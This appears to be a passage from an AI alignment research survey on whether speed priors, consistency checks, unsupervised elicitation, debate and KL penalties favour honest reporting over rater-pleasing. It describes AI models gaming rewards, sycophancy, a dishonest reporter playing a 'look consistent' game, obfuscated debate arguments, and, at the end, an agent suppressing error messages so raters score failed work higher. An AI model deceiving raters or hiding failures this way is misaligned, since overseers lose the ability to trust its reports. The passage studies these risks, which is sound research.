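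One commenter objected that a strong depth penalty need not produce a lookup table. A table's depth grows with the logarithm of its size, so a rule that only checks whether a number is odd is shallower than a table of the answers. Hubinger replied that realistic tasks are rarely so shallow. The scrambling rule above fits this reply because its depth is up to 5,000, compared with 14 for the smaller table. The commenter also suggested measuring speed in a physical model where wires take up space and signals take time to travel along them. A giant table would be slow in that model because signals would have to cross it.

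A speed prior may also lose its effect if the trained model itself searches for a way to solve each problem. If the model tests 1,000 methods that each take about as long to run as the one it chooses, making the chosen method twice as fast saves only about 0.05 percent of the total time. A fast search would use the first workable method instead of comparing them all for speed. That method is probably easy to specify, so the model's answers could come from a simple method instead of a fast one. Hubinger conceded that simplicity priors have a similar problem, because the simplest search might not select the simplest method.

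The experimental evidence against speed priors comes from double descent. As networks grow, their error on new data often falls, then rises to a peak near the smallest size that fits the training data perfectly, and then falls again. Choosing the smallest network that fits would therefore give one of the worst results. A commenter replied that these experiments vary the width of the layers, which hardly changes how long a network takes to run if its depth stays the same. The evidence counts mainly against penalizing size. Hubinger had already granted that it does not count against penalizing depth, since networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform about equally well.

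Hubinger concluded that favoring speed would probably make AI safer, though perhaps less capable. In a follow-up, Hubinger and a collaborator called a circuit-size prior the most promising approach on offer and tried to improve it. They built on the earlier idea of penalizing reporters that work with many different predictors. Roughly, their prior favors the reporter with the lowest value of

gates in the reporter − gates in the smallest predictor that lets it answer the training questions correctly.

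The direct translator needs the whole predictor, while the human simulator needs only the part that models a person. Each policy's score is its size minus the size of the part of the predictor it needs, and the lower score wins. Suppose the translator has 12 million gates, the simulator 5 million and the predictor 10 million, of which 1 million model a person. The translator scores 12 − 10 = 2 million and the simulator scores 5 − 1 = 4 million, so the translator wins although it is larger. With a predictor of 6 million gates, the translator would score 6 million and lose to the simulator's 4 million.

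This version also blocks the trick of memorizing the predictor. If the simulator checks its predictor gate by gate, each check adds at least one gate to the reporter and only one to the smallest predictor that passes, so the simulator gains no advantage. Hubinger and the collaborator could not completely rule out a more efficient check.

### Do transformers favor fast policies?

Most current language models are transformers, which run each token, or piece of a word, through a fixed number of layers. A policy that needs only half the layers for an answer therefore saves no computation. The fixed depth limits how many sequential reasoning steps fit into one token, which would put whichever policy needs more steps at a disadvantage, but ordinary training does not reward a policy for using fewer steps than the limit allows.

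Written reasoning changes this, because the model runs its stack of layers again for each extra token. Penalizing long reasoning therefore explicitly penalizes running time. *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* suggests that developers could also create a speed prior inside the stack by attaching an output to every layer and rewarding early answers. This proposal resembles the penalty on reading downstream variables.

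A bias toward small circuits might arise without any of these measures. In *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, Jacot (2025) studied residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. For a broad class of functions that are hard to approximate, he proves that minimizing a certain weighted sum of the parameters nearly minimizes circuit size, though the resulting circuit can be as large as the square of the smallest possible size. If the smallest circuit has 1,000 gates, the network might find one with a million, and the difference in size between the honest and rater-pleasing policies could easily fall within that range. Transformers also have residual connections, but the theorem does not cover their attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens.

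In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) caution that practical training methods may not minimize Jacot's measure at all. They also discuss a proof that random settings of a wide network's parameters are disproportionately likely to compute functions that a much narrower network could compute. This suggests another way small circuits could arise, but the consequences for practical training methods are still unknown.

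Experiments on transformers mostly find a preference for simplicity. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) summarizes evidence that transformers favor functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, and that they learn the shortest RASP program that fits the data. RASP is a language designed to mirror a transformer's operations. It has no open-ended loops, so a short RASP program also performs few operations, and the preference for short programs may be partly a preference for speed.

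No experiment appears to have trained a model with and without a speed penalty and tested whether it becomes honest or rater-pleasing. The nearest evidence concerns how much computation models use when they say false things. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to lie about simple facts, such as the capital of Australia. The model computed possible lies while processing the formatting tokens between the question and its answer. Disabling part of this processing often made it tell the truth, whereas truthful answers did not rely on those tokens in the same way. Lying therefore used extra computation, but the model runs all its layers on those tokens whether or not it lies, so training would not have penalized the extra computation.

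In reasoning models, the extra work can show up as extra text. In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) gave three models 210 multiple-choice questions and told them to play a truth-teller, a liar or someone who speaks without regard for truth. All three models wrote the least reasoning when playing the truth-teller. The researchers had expected the indifferent role to need the least, because it doesn't require working out the right answer. Some of the extra reasoning may therefore come from interpreting an odd instruction. A policy learned from raters would have no such instruction to interpret, and it would give the true answer to most questions.

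Experiments on sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, come closer to rater-pleasing. They give little support to the hope that a model reaches the correct answer early and changes it later. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) estimated which answer a model would give if it stopped at each layer. Around layers 16 to 19, the estimates shifted toward the correct answer when the prompt contained no opinion, and toward the user's wrong answer when it did. With the opinion present, no layer strongly favored the correct answer, so stopping the model early would not have made it honest. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found that three kinds of sycophancy were clearly distinguishable in a model's internal activity by layer 18, but did not produce noticeably different output predictions until about layer 23. A reporter that avoided the last layers could therefore still read information about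 how to please the user.

Penalizing written reasoning might have more effect. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) trained probes to detect sycophancy in four reasoning models. The probes were 55 to 68 percent accurate before the reasoning began, where chance was 50 percent, and 73 to 78 percent accurate by the sentence where the model settled on agreeing with the user. A limit on reasoning length might reduce this drift toward agreement, but it would also give the model less opportunity to work out the correct answer.

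## Whether pressure to stay consistent favors the truth

A penalty on computation favors honesty only if pleasing the rater takes more computation than telling the truth, and on a single question it may not. Developers could try to make it take more by comparing the answers to many questions. True answers agree because they describe the same world, so a model that reports what it has worked out needs no extra computation to make its answers agree, while a model that invents them does. With enough cross-checking, honesty might become the policy that takes the least computation.

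### Fifty-five questions about a diamond

Suppose raters ask a model, for each of ten hours, whether the diamond was in the vault. For each of the 45 pairs of hours, they also ask whether the diamond's status was the same at both. The answers about single hours determine the answers about pairs, so a model that answers at random will almost certainly contradict itself.

| Hours | Questions | Chance that random answers agree | Stories that pass every check |
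|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 in 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 in 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 15 | 1 in 1,024 | 32 |
| 10 | 55 | 1 in 35 trillion | 1,024 |

Even a single lie takes extra work to keep consistent. If the diamond was missing only at the sixth hour and the model denies this, it must also change nine answers about pairs.

But only a model that makes up each answer separately has this burden. If the model starts from one story and derives its answers from it, any of 1,024 stories will pass. One of them, that the diamond never left, is very easy to store and is also what a rater believes after watching a doctored video.

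Raters could question separate copies of the model that cannot communicate. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory, in which a weak checker can verify far more claims by questioning two provers who cannot communicate than by questioning one. The result holds even if the provers plan together beforehand, but it relies on checks that make any plan unlikely to get a false claim accepted. The vault questions lack such checks, because two copies that both say the diamond never left will always agree.

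### The "look consistent" game

Christiano and colleagues proposed running the predictor on many inputs and penalizing the reporter if its answers form a pattern that people find implausible. For example, the reporter might mention tampering when it is obvious on camera but not in a nearly identical case where it is hidden. That would suggest the reporter is a human simulator.

Their more detailed example involves a plan that repeatedly accesses one location in the vault's memory. The predictor represents the fact that this helps corrupt the camera, and assigns a 49 percent chance to tampering and a 1 percent chance to the vault really stopping the thief. The predicted video therefore shows a diamond about half the time. A person who doesn't understand the mechanism puts both chances at 1 percent.

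The direct translator reports tampering in 49 percent of cases and a safe diamond in 1 percent, with no correlation between the two. The human simulator instead infers causes from the video, as a person would. When the diamond appears, the person considers tampering and a safe diamond equally likely explanations. The simulator therefore reports each in about 25 percent of cases but hardly ever reports both, whereas unrelated reports would coincide in about 6 percent of cases. Raters could penalize this negative correlation without knowing which answers are wrong.

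However, a dishonest reporter could learn to play what Christiano and colleagues call the "look consistent" game. It would start with what a person would believe, look for correlations that reveal its dishonesty, and adjust its answers to remove them. Human beliefs are already mostly consistent, so the reporter would have to repair only the remaining inconsistencies.

The reporter has to identify where human expectations are wrong to make these repairs. Doing so might require running the predictor many times, which would take a lot of compute if the predictor is very large. But a model twice the size of the human's might reveal the same errors, and running it would take almost no compute compared with running a predictor a trillion times larger. The dishonest reporter might even look more consistent than an honest one, because raters judge consistency by their own understanding of the world,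 and true answers fail some of their checks.

Christiano and colleagues call their own argument "very far from watertight". They suspect that some way to cheat always exists, because otherwise consistency checks alone would determine the truth. But they only sketched the cheating strategy, and they did not show that an intermediate model that takes little compute would be available for every kind of check. Some check might still give honest translation a large advantage. Even if honest reporting did not score best in training, a reporter that used translation as a shortcut would contain a translator, which developers might be able to extract.

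Another difficulty, raised in the Alignment Research Center's prize contest, is that consistency checks do not constrain answers about facts unrelated to the other questions, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Developers can leave out such questions, but not the question of whether tampering occurred. When tampering is plausible but undetectable, the observations fit either answer.

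### Searching a network for consistent answers

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, a method that uses consistency to look for truth inside a trained model. The method runs the model on a yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, once with "Yes" attached and once with "No". It records the model's internal activity each time and subtracts the average activity for that ending. A linear probe then turns each result into a probability that the version is true, giving p(yes) and p(no).

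No one tells the probe which answers are right. Training minimizes the average over all questions of

(p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))² + min(p(yes), p(no))².

The first term measures inconsistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could make this term zero by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalizes lack of confidence.

| p(yes) | p(no) | Inconsistency | Lack of confidence | Total loss |
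|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss, so Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the better result.

Across ten datasets, the probes averaged 71.2 percent accuracy. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias toward one answer, gave 67.2 percent, and probes trained on correct labels reached 83.7 percent. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 percent when it was asked directly, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. This is encouraging, but the prompts did not mislead most of the other models.

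Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking an arbitrary property instead of truth. The property can be any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. The probe outputs 1 and 0 when the property holds, and 0 and 1 when it doesn't. The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could compute the property. As with the two reporters, which probe training finds depends on inductive bias.

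They then tested which property training finds. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. The probes' accuracy at judging whether a review was positive fell to chance, and many of them detected the added word perfectly. In another test, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her a random opinion of the review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A policy that pleases raters has to track something similar to an opinion that everyone copies.

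Farquhar and colleagues also cite evidence that consistency contributed little to the original success. A standard statistical method with no consistency term, which finds the main direction of variation between the "Yes" and "No" versions, worked about 97 to 98 percent as well.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used a richer kind of coherence. Their method, internal coherence maximization, looks for a set of true-or-false labels with a high value of

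α × (predictability) − (number of contradictions).

Predictability is the sum of the log probabilities that a pretrained model gives to each label, given all the others. The constant α sets its weight in the score. The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck.

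Suppose the model has to label as true or false "honesty is more harmless than lying", "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", and the reverse of each. The labels are logically consistent as long as each statement and its reverse get different ones. Calling both reversed statements true would be as consistent as calling both originals true. The method rejects the reversed labeling because the pretrained model assigns it a lower probability.

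Wen and colleagues then trained models on the labels they found.

| Task | Trained on the method's labels | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics | 77.0% | 78.1% with correct labels |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% with correct labels |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% with human labels |
| Guessing which blog post a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% with correct labels |

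The last task is the most relevant to rater-pleasing, because people were right only about 60 percent of the time. A method that only reproduced human judgments could not have reached 80 percent. Coherence can therefore bring out knowledge that raters lack, at least when the pretrained model clearly represents the concept the task is about.

The method fails when the model has no such concept. Wen and colleagues built a set of poem comparisons in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than chance. They also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, which on average matched a version trained with human labels, though it did worse at mathematics and coding. But a reward model scored both assistants, so this result shows only that their answers got equally good ratings.

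In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested several methods on harder cases, including contrast-consistent search and a less compute-intensive relative of internal coherence maximization. In one test, the methods had to pick which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. With extra punctuation, most lost less than 5 points. On a set of political statements, nearly all the methods sorted by political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy.

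The methods were also about as confident about political value judgments as about arithmetic. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) had proposed correcting for distracting features by grouping similar examples and subtracting each group's average activity. Canavan and colleagues tried this, but it did not change their conclusions. They warn that such failures could go unnoticed, since developers would use these methods mainly where they have no correct labels to check against.

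### Where the truth comes from

If nobody supplies correct labels, the accuracy has to come from the pretrained model. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) formalize this claim in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the log of its joint probability under a model. The joint probability is the probability of the first answer times that of the second given the first, and so on. The most coherent set takes the fewest bits to encode using that model. They prove that, among penalties on description length, the one based on the model closest to the process that generates correct answers gives the best worst-case guarantee of accuracy. They argue that in practice this is a pretrained model.

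The guarantee is weak if the pretrained model gives a false story a higher probability than the true one. Suppose it gives three true answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8 in turn, and three answers based on a popular misconception 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9. The true set has a joint probability of 0.26 and takes about 2 bits to encode, while the false set has a joint probability of 0.49 and takes about 1, so maximizing coherence selects the false set.

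In Krestnikov's experiments, models preferred correct mathematics to random errors but mostly did not prefer it to a consistent false rule. This shows how a model could come to favor a false story. When the false rule supplied 60 percent of the training solutions, the model preferred the false solution in 72 percent of comparisons. When it supplied 80 percent, the model preferred the false solution in 90 percent.

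The same held for ordinary text. Krestnikov made one fixed set of substitutions in Wikipedia paragraphs, such as replacing every mention of France with Japan, and mixed the altered paragraphs in equal parts with unaltered ones. Small models trained on this mix ranked the original higher in only 46 to 49 percent of comparisons, so consistent falsehoods did as well as the truth.

Krestnikov first reported that adding a second false rule was enough to make models favor the truth, but later withdrew the claim. Comparing the correct answer with only one wrong answer had exaggerated the effect, because the two false rules split the probability of a wrong answer between them. When Krestnikov counted both wrong answers, the correct answer had a probability of 47.9 percent with one false rule and 47.8 percent with two, so the disagreement between false rules had made the correct answer rank higher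 without making it more probable.

### Cross-examination and obfuscated arguments

In debate, a proposed training method, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. This strengthens consistency checks, because an opponent who knows the subject chooses which claims to challenge. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested the method with people as debaters and judges. One dishonest tactic was to use an ambiguous term and decide later what it meant. Cross-examination prevents this by letting the opponent question a copy of the speaker that has not seen the later exchanges. If the copy gives a different meaning, the judge can see the contradiction.

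But a dishonest debater could still make an obfuscated argument, one that contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Suppose the debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges, and asserts for each range that it contains no factor. A quick test can show that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. The honest debater would know that at least one of the 1,000 assertions is false, but not which one. If only one is false, challenging an assertion at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it. The judge can't reject all long arguments, because some true claims also need them.

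In a debate, checking for consistency is harder on the honest side. The UK's AI Security Institute describes the problem as an easy strategy for the dishonest debater that forces an honest opponent to solve a much harder problem. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this is hard to avoid. A computation that an AI can do quickly may become impossibly long when written in steps a person can judge. Debaters therefore have to split it into smaller claims and examine only some of them, so a dishonest debater can hide an error in the rest.

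Barnes and Christiano had no solution. Researchers have since designed prover-estimator debate, a protocol meant to let the honest side win without doing much more work than its opponent, but the proof that it does so depends on assumptions about the arguments.

### When consistency helps

Checking for consistency works best against errors that have separate causes. Guesses and slips tend to contradict one another, and someone who can find the contradiction can reject them without knowing the right answer. Errors with a common cause, such as a popular misconception or a doctored video, tend to agree, so cross-checking removes only the inconsistent versions of the false story.

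In the vault example, the checks leave 1,024 stories, and raters need evidence from outside the model's answers to tell them apart. Each hour that raters can verify independently halves the number, so verifying all ten would leave only the truth. But a well-hidden theft happens in an hour that nobody can verify. If the raters are also sure that the diamond never left, the true answer will look inconsistent to them.

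## Formal models of rater error, KL penalties and optimization pressure

If raters reject a true answer because it looks wrong to them, the honest policy earns less reward than the policy of seeming correct. The two are then no longer tied, so simplicity or speed doesn't act as the tiebreaker. Formal models of optimization cover this case, and their results depend heavily on how strongly training optimizes for reward.

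Developers often restrain that push with a KL penalty, a cost for moving the model's answers away from those of the model it started from. The cost is β times the KL divergence, which is

KL = Σ π(y) × log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, π(y) is the probability after training, and the sum runs over all possible answers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a model gives an answer 5 percent of the time before training and every time after, the KL divergence is log(20), or about 3 nats.

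### The best policy under a KL penalty

The best policy has the highest average reward after subtracting the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it for a single question, using a Lagrange multiplier λ to keep the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives, for an answer with reward r(y),

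r(y) − β × (log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy therefore multiplies each starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, and a smaller β makes the growth steeper. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards.

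Suppose the starting model gives a correct answer to a hard question 60 percent of the time, a persuasive wrong answer 5 percent and a plainly wrong answer 35 percent. Raters score these answers 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2, respectively.

| β | Correct | Persuasive but wrong | Plainly wrong | Average score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 5% | 35% | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 8% | 14% | 0.73 | 0.12 |
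| 0.19 | 86% | 12% | 2% | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 18% | 0.1% | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| 0.04 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.85 | 1.07 |
| 0.02 | 7% | 93% | 0% | 0.89 | 2.54 |

Moderate pressure helps because it removes plainly wrong answers. Accuracy peaks at about 86 percent near β = 0.19. By then few plainly wrong answers remain, and further pressure mostly replaces correct answers with persuasive wrong ones. At β = 0.048 accuracy has fallen back to 60 percent. The average score rises throughout, so developers who watched only the scores would see steady improvement.

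### What moves the crossover

The persuasive answer overtakes the correct one when exp(0.1/β) equals 12, the starting odds in favor of the correct answer. That happens at β = 0.1 / log(12), or about 0.04. In general,

crossover β = (extra score for the wrong answer) / log(starting odds of correct to persuasive).

Always giving the persuasive answer earns 0.1 more reward than always giving the correct one, but it increases the KL divergence from the reference model by about 2.5 nats more. The extra reward exceeds the extra KL penalty when β is below 0.04.

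| Extra score for the wrong answer | Odds 12 to 1 | Odds 120 to 1 | Odds 1,200 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.021 | 0.014 |
| 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.042 | 0.028 |

Halving the raters' error halves the crossover. Making the persuasive answer 100 times rarer at the start only lowers the crossover from 0.040 to 0.014, because it depends on the logarithm of the starting odds. Starting with a model that rarely says persuasive falsehoods therefore gives little protection against strong optimization. If raters score the correct answer highest, there is no crossover, and more optimization pressure always makes the model more accurate.

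Without a KL penalty, the best policy always gives the persuasive answer, even if that answer was rare at first. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this tendency toward a single outcome to the goal of maximizing average reward. A KL penalty counteracts the tendency but doesn't remove its cause, and developers have to tune the penalty carefully.

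The formula applies to each question separately. Suppose raters can check a second question and rate its persuasive wrong answer only 0.3. At β = 0.02, the best policy answers that question correctly almost every time but still answers the first correctly only 7 percent of the time. The optimum is therefore a conditional policy that answers truthfully unless raters cannot check, in which case it usually gives the persuasive wrong answer.

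### Best-of-n sampling

Developers can also apply pressure without further training. In best-of-n sampling, the starting model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of each answer y:

(chance that one draw scores no higher than y)ⁿ − (chance that one draw scores lower than y)ⁿ.

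In the example, a single draw scores no higher than the correct answer 95 percent of the time and lower 35 percent of the time. The correct answer therefore wins among n draws with probability 0.95ⁿ − 0.35ⁿ.

| n | Correct | Persuasive but wrong | Actual KL | log n − (n − 1)/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 81% | 14% | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 14 | 49% | 51% | 1.09 | 1.71 |
| 50 | 8% | 92% | 2.53 | 2.93 |

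Accuracy peaks at three samples, and the persuasive answer becomes the most likely choice at 14. The size of the raters' error makes no difference here because the choice depends only on how the answers rank. A persuasive answer that scored 0.801 would be chosen as often as one that scored 0.9.

The last column gives a formula that researchers had long used for the KL divergence of best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is an upper bound. For a model with two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log(2), or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without bound as n increases. The formula is nearly right when the model is unlikely to draw the same answer twice, as with long open-ended replies.

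### Overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. Human ratings on the scale they needed would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgments and then optimized answers against those. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that true reward followed

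d × (a − b × d) for best-of-n, and

d × (a − b × log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b differ between the methods. Roughly, a measures the early gain and b measures how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

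Larger reward models had a smaller b, so answers could move further before true reward fell. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not raise the true reward at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

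The "true" reward in these curves is the score from a stand-in for the raters. The curves therefore show how a reward model differs from its raters, but not where the raters are wrong. A persuasive wrong answer that the raters preferred would count as a success, so a curve could rise while accuracy fell. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

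Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of data. They model the true rewards of possible answers as draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain over the starting model is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K passes roughly log(pM), moving further brings nothing, because the comparisons contain no more information about which answers are better. Data raises this ceiling slowly. Going from pM = 1,000 to pM = 1,000,000 lifts it from 3.9σ to 5.4σ.

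Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak reward grew with the square root of log M, as predicted, even when random noise had changed a third of the labels. They tested best-of-n and a direct reweighting of sampled answers, but did not train a policy. The judge's scores again defined the truth, so the judge itself could not be wrong.

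A reward model's scores can rise while the answers it selects get no better. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a share of the training pairs and used the resulting reward models for best-of-n selection with up to 64 answers. With half the pairs swapped, the labels contained no information, and the chosen answers scored no better than random ones under a reward model trained on unswapped labels. The corrupted reward model's own score for the chosen answer still rose with every increase in n, because the highest of several scores tends to rise as more are added, regardless of what they measure.

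The damage also depended on which pairs were mislabeled. Swapping the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the closest scores nearly destroyed the reward model's signal, while swapping them on the 30 percent with the widest gaps left it largely intact. Wu also expects people's judgments to be least stable on close pairs. In a separate test, Wu asked 50 people to explain their choices between AI answers and sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They missed 91 percent of these switches.

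### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors

Whether a KL penalty can limit the effect of reward errors depends partly on how common extreme errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the reward as the true value of an answer plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. One answer in a billion then has an error above 1,000. A model that gives such answers 1 percent of the time raises its average reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats from the original model. Errors above a million occur once in 10¹⁸ answers, but a model that gives them once in 100,000 answers gains the same 10 points with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. A policy can therefore raise its average reward without limit, with almost no KL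 divergence, by producing ever more extreme errors. Nearly all its answers stay the same, so its true value hardly improves. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

If the chance of an error above x is e^−x instead, gaining the same 10 points takes about 10 nats, however extreme the errors are. Such error is called light-tailed, and the KL penalty still limits how much a policy can gain from it. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and value are both light-tailed and independent, and value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true value of the best policy without limit.

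The weak point of this theorem is its assumption that rater error is independent of quality. That assumption fails when a misconception makes raters prefer a particular falsehood. In the worked example, scores between 0 and 1 rule out heavy tails, but accuracy still falls to 7 percent because the raters' mistake favors the wrong answer.

Even when raters are right on average, selecting for high ratings may not find the best answers. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the true values of answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Ratings of middling answers, those within 1 of the average, have random errors with a standard deviation of 2, and ratings of all other answers are exact. The top ratings then go almost entirely to middling answers with large positive errors, so stronger selection cannot push true value beyond the middling range. Something similar could happen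 if raters judged vague answers less reliably than clear ones.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama model roughly followed a bell curve. A search for high-scoring strings of tokens found some very unlikely ones, but using the best of them 1 percent of the time would increase the KL divergence by 13 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02. These results suggest light tails, though the tests could not cover every possible text. If the tails are light, the decline that Gao and colleagues saw probably comes from errors that depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

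### When training makes a model more agreeable

A user's stated opinion is one source of errors that depend on what the answer says. Shapira and colleagues apply the formula for the best policy to prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. Training changes the share of agreeing answers by

p₁ × p₀ × (m₁ − m₀) / Z.

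Here p₁ and p₀ are the starting shares of agreeing and correcting answers, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) within each group. Agreement grows if and only if m₁ is larger than m₀.

Suppose the persuasive wrong answer in the worked example is the one the user believes. At β = 0.5, the formula gives an increase in agreement with the user from 5 to 8 percent. Accuracy also rises, from 60 to 78 percent, because plainly wrong answers become rarer. A model can therefore become more accurate and more sycophantic in the same training run.

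When the pressure is weak, the group with the higher average reward becomes more common. Strong pressure can reverse this, because a few answers with very high rewards dominate the exponential average. In the example, wrong answers have an average reward of 0.29 and the correct answer has a reward of 0.8, so weak pressure makes wrong answers rarer. Once β falls below 0.048, the persuasive wrong answers are enough to make wrong answers more common than they were at the start.

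Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in average reward to the raters. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' preferences, agreeing answers get the higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds of raters preferring them, taken over all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting answer, is positive. Raters can therefore favor the agreeing answer in most pairs while correcting answers get the higher average reward. For example, if raters prefer the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1 percent of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds is about −0.09 and weak optimization pressure reduces agreement.

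They also derive the smallest correction that stops agreement from growing. Developers subtract

λ = β × log(m₁ / m₀)

from the reward of every agreeing answer if m₁ is larger, and nothing otherwise. Of all policies that agree with false beliefs no more than the starting model did, this produces the one closest to the original RLHF policy. At β = 0.02 in the example, λ is 0.109. The persuasive answer drops back to 5 percent and accuracy rises from 7 to 95 percent.

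To apply the correction, developers need a reliable detector of agreement, and training may exploit the detector's mistakes. They also need to know which of the user's beliefs are false, but they don't know this for questions that nobody can check. On those questions, the correction could penalize agreement with a user who is right.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement. They had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts containing a false belief. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. On those prompts, best-of-n sampling made the model agree more as n grew, and on the others it made the model agree less. These results support the predicted direction of change for questions with known answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is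 worse when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the replies, because that person may hold the false belief in the prompt.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters may also prefer a bad result because they cannot see what went wrong. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a rater who sees only some of what an AI system does, forms a belief about the rest and scores the expected result. The owner of the vault, who sees only the camera's picture, is such a rater.

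In their main example, an AI agent installs two pieces of software and the rater reads the log. The first installation succeeds, which earns 1 point, and the second fails, which loses 5. A rater who sees the error message scores the work at −4. But the agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the rater then thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a hidden failure and an 80 percent chance that the agent never tried the second installation, the expected score is 1 − 0.2 × 5 = 0, which is 4 points higher even though the second installation still fails.

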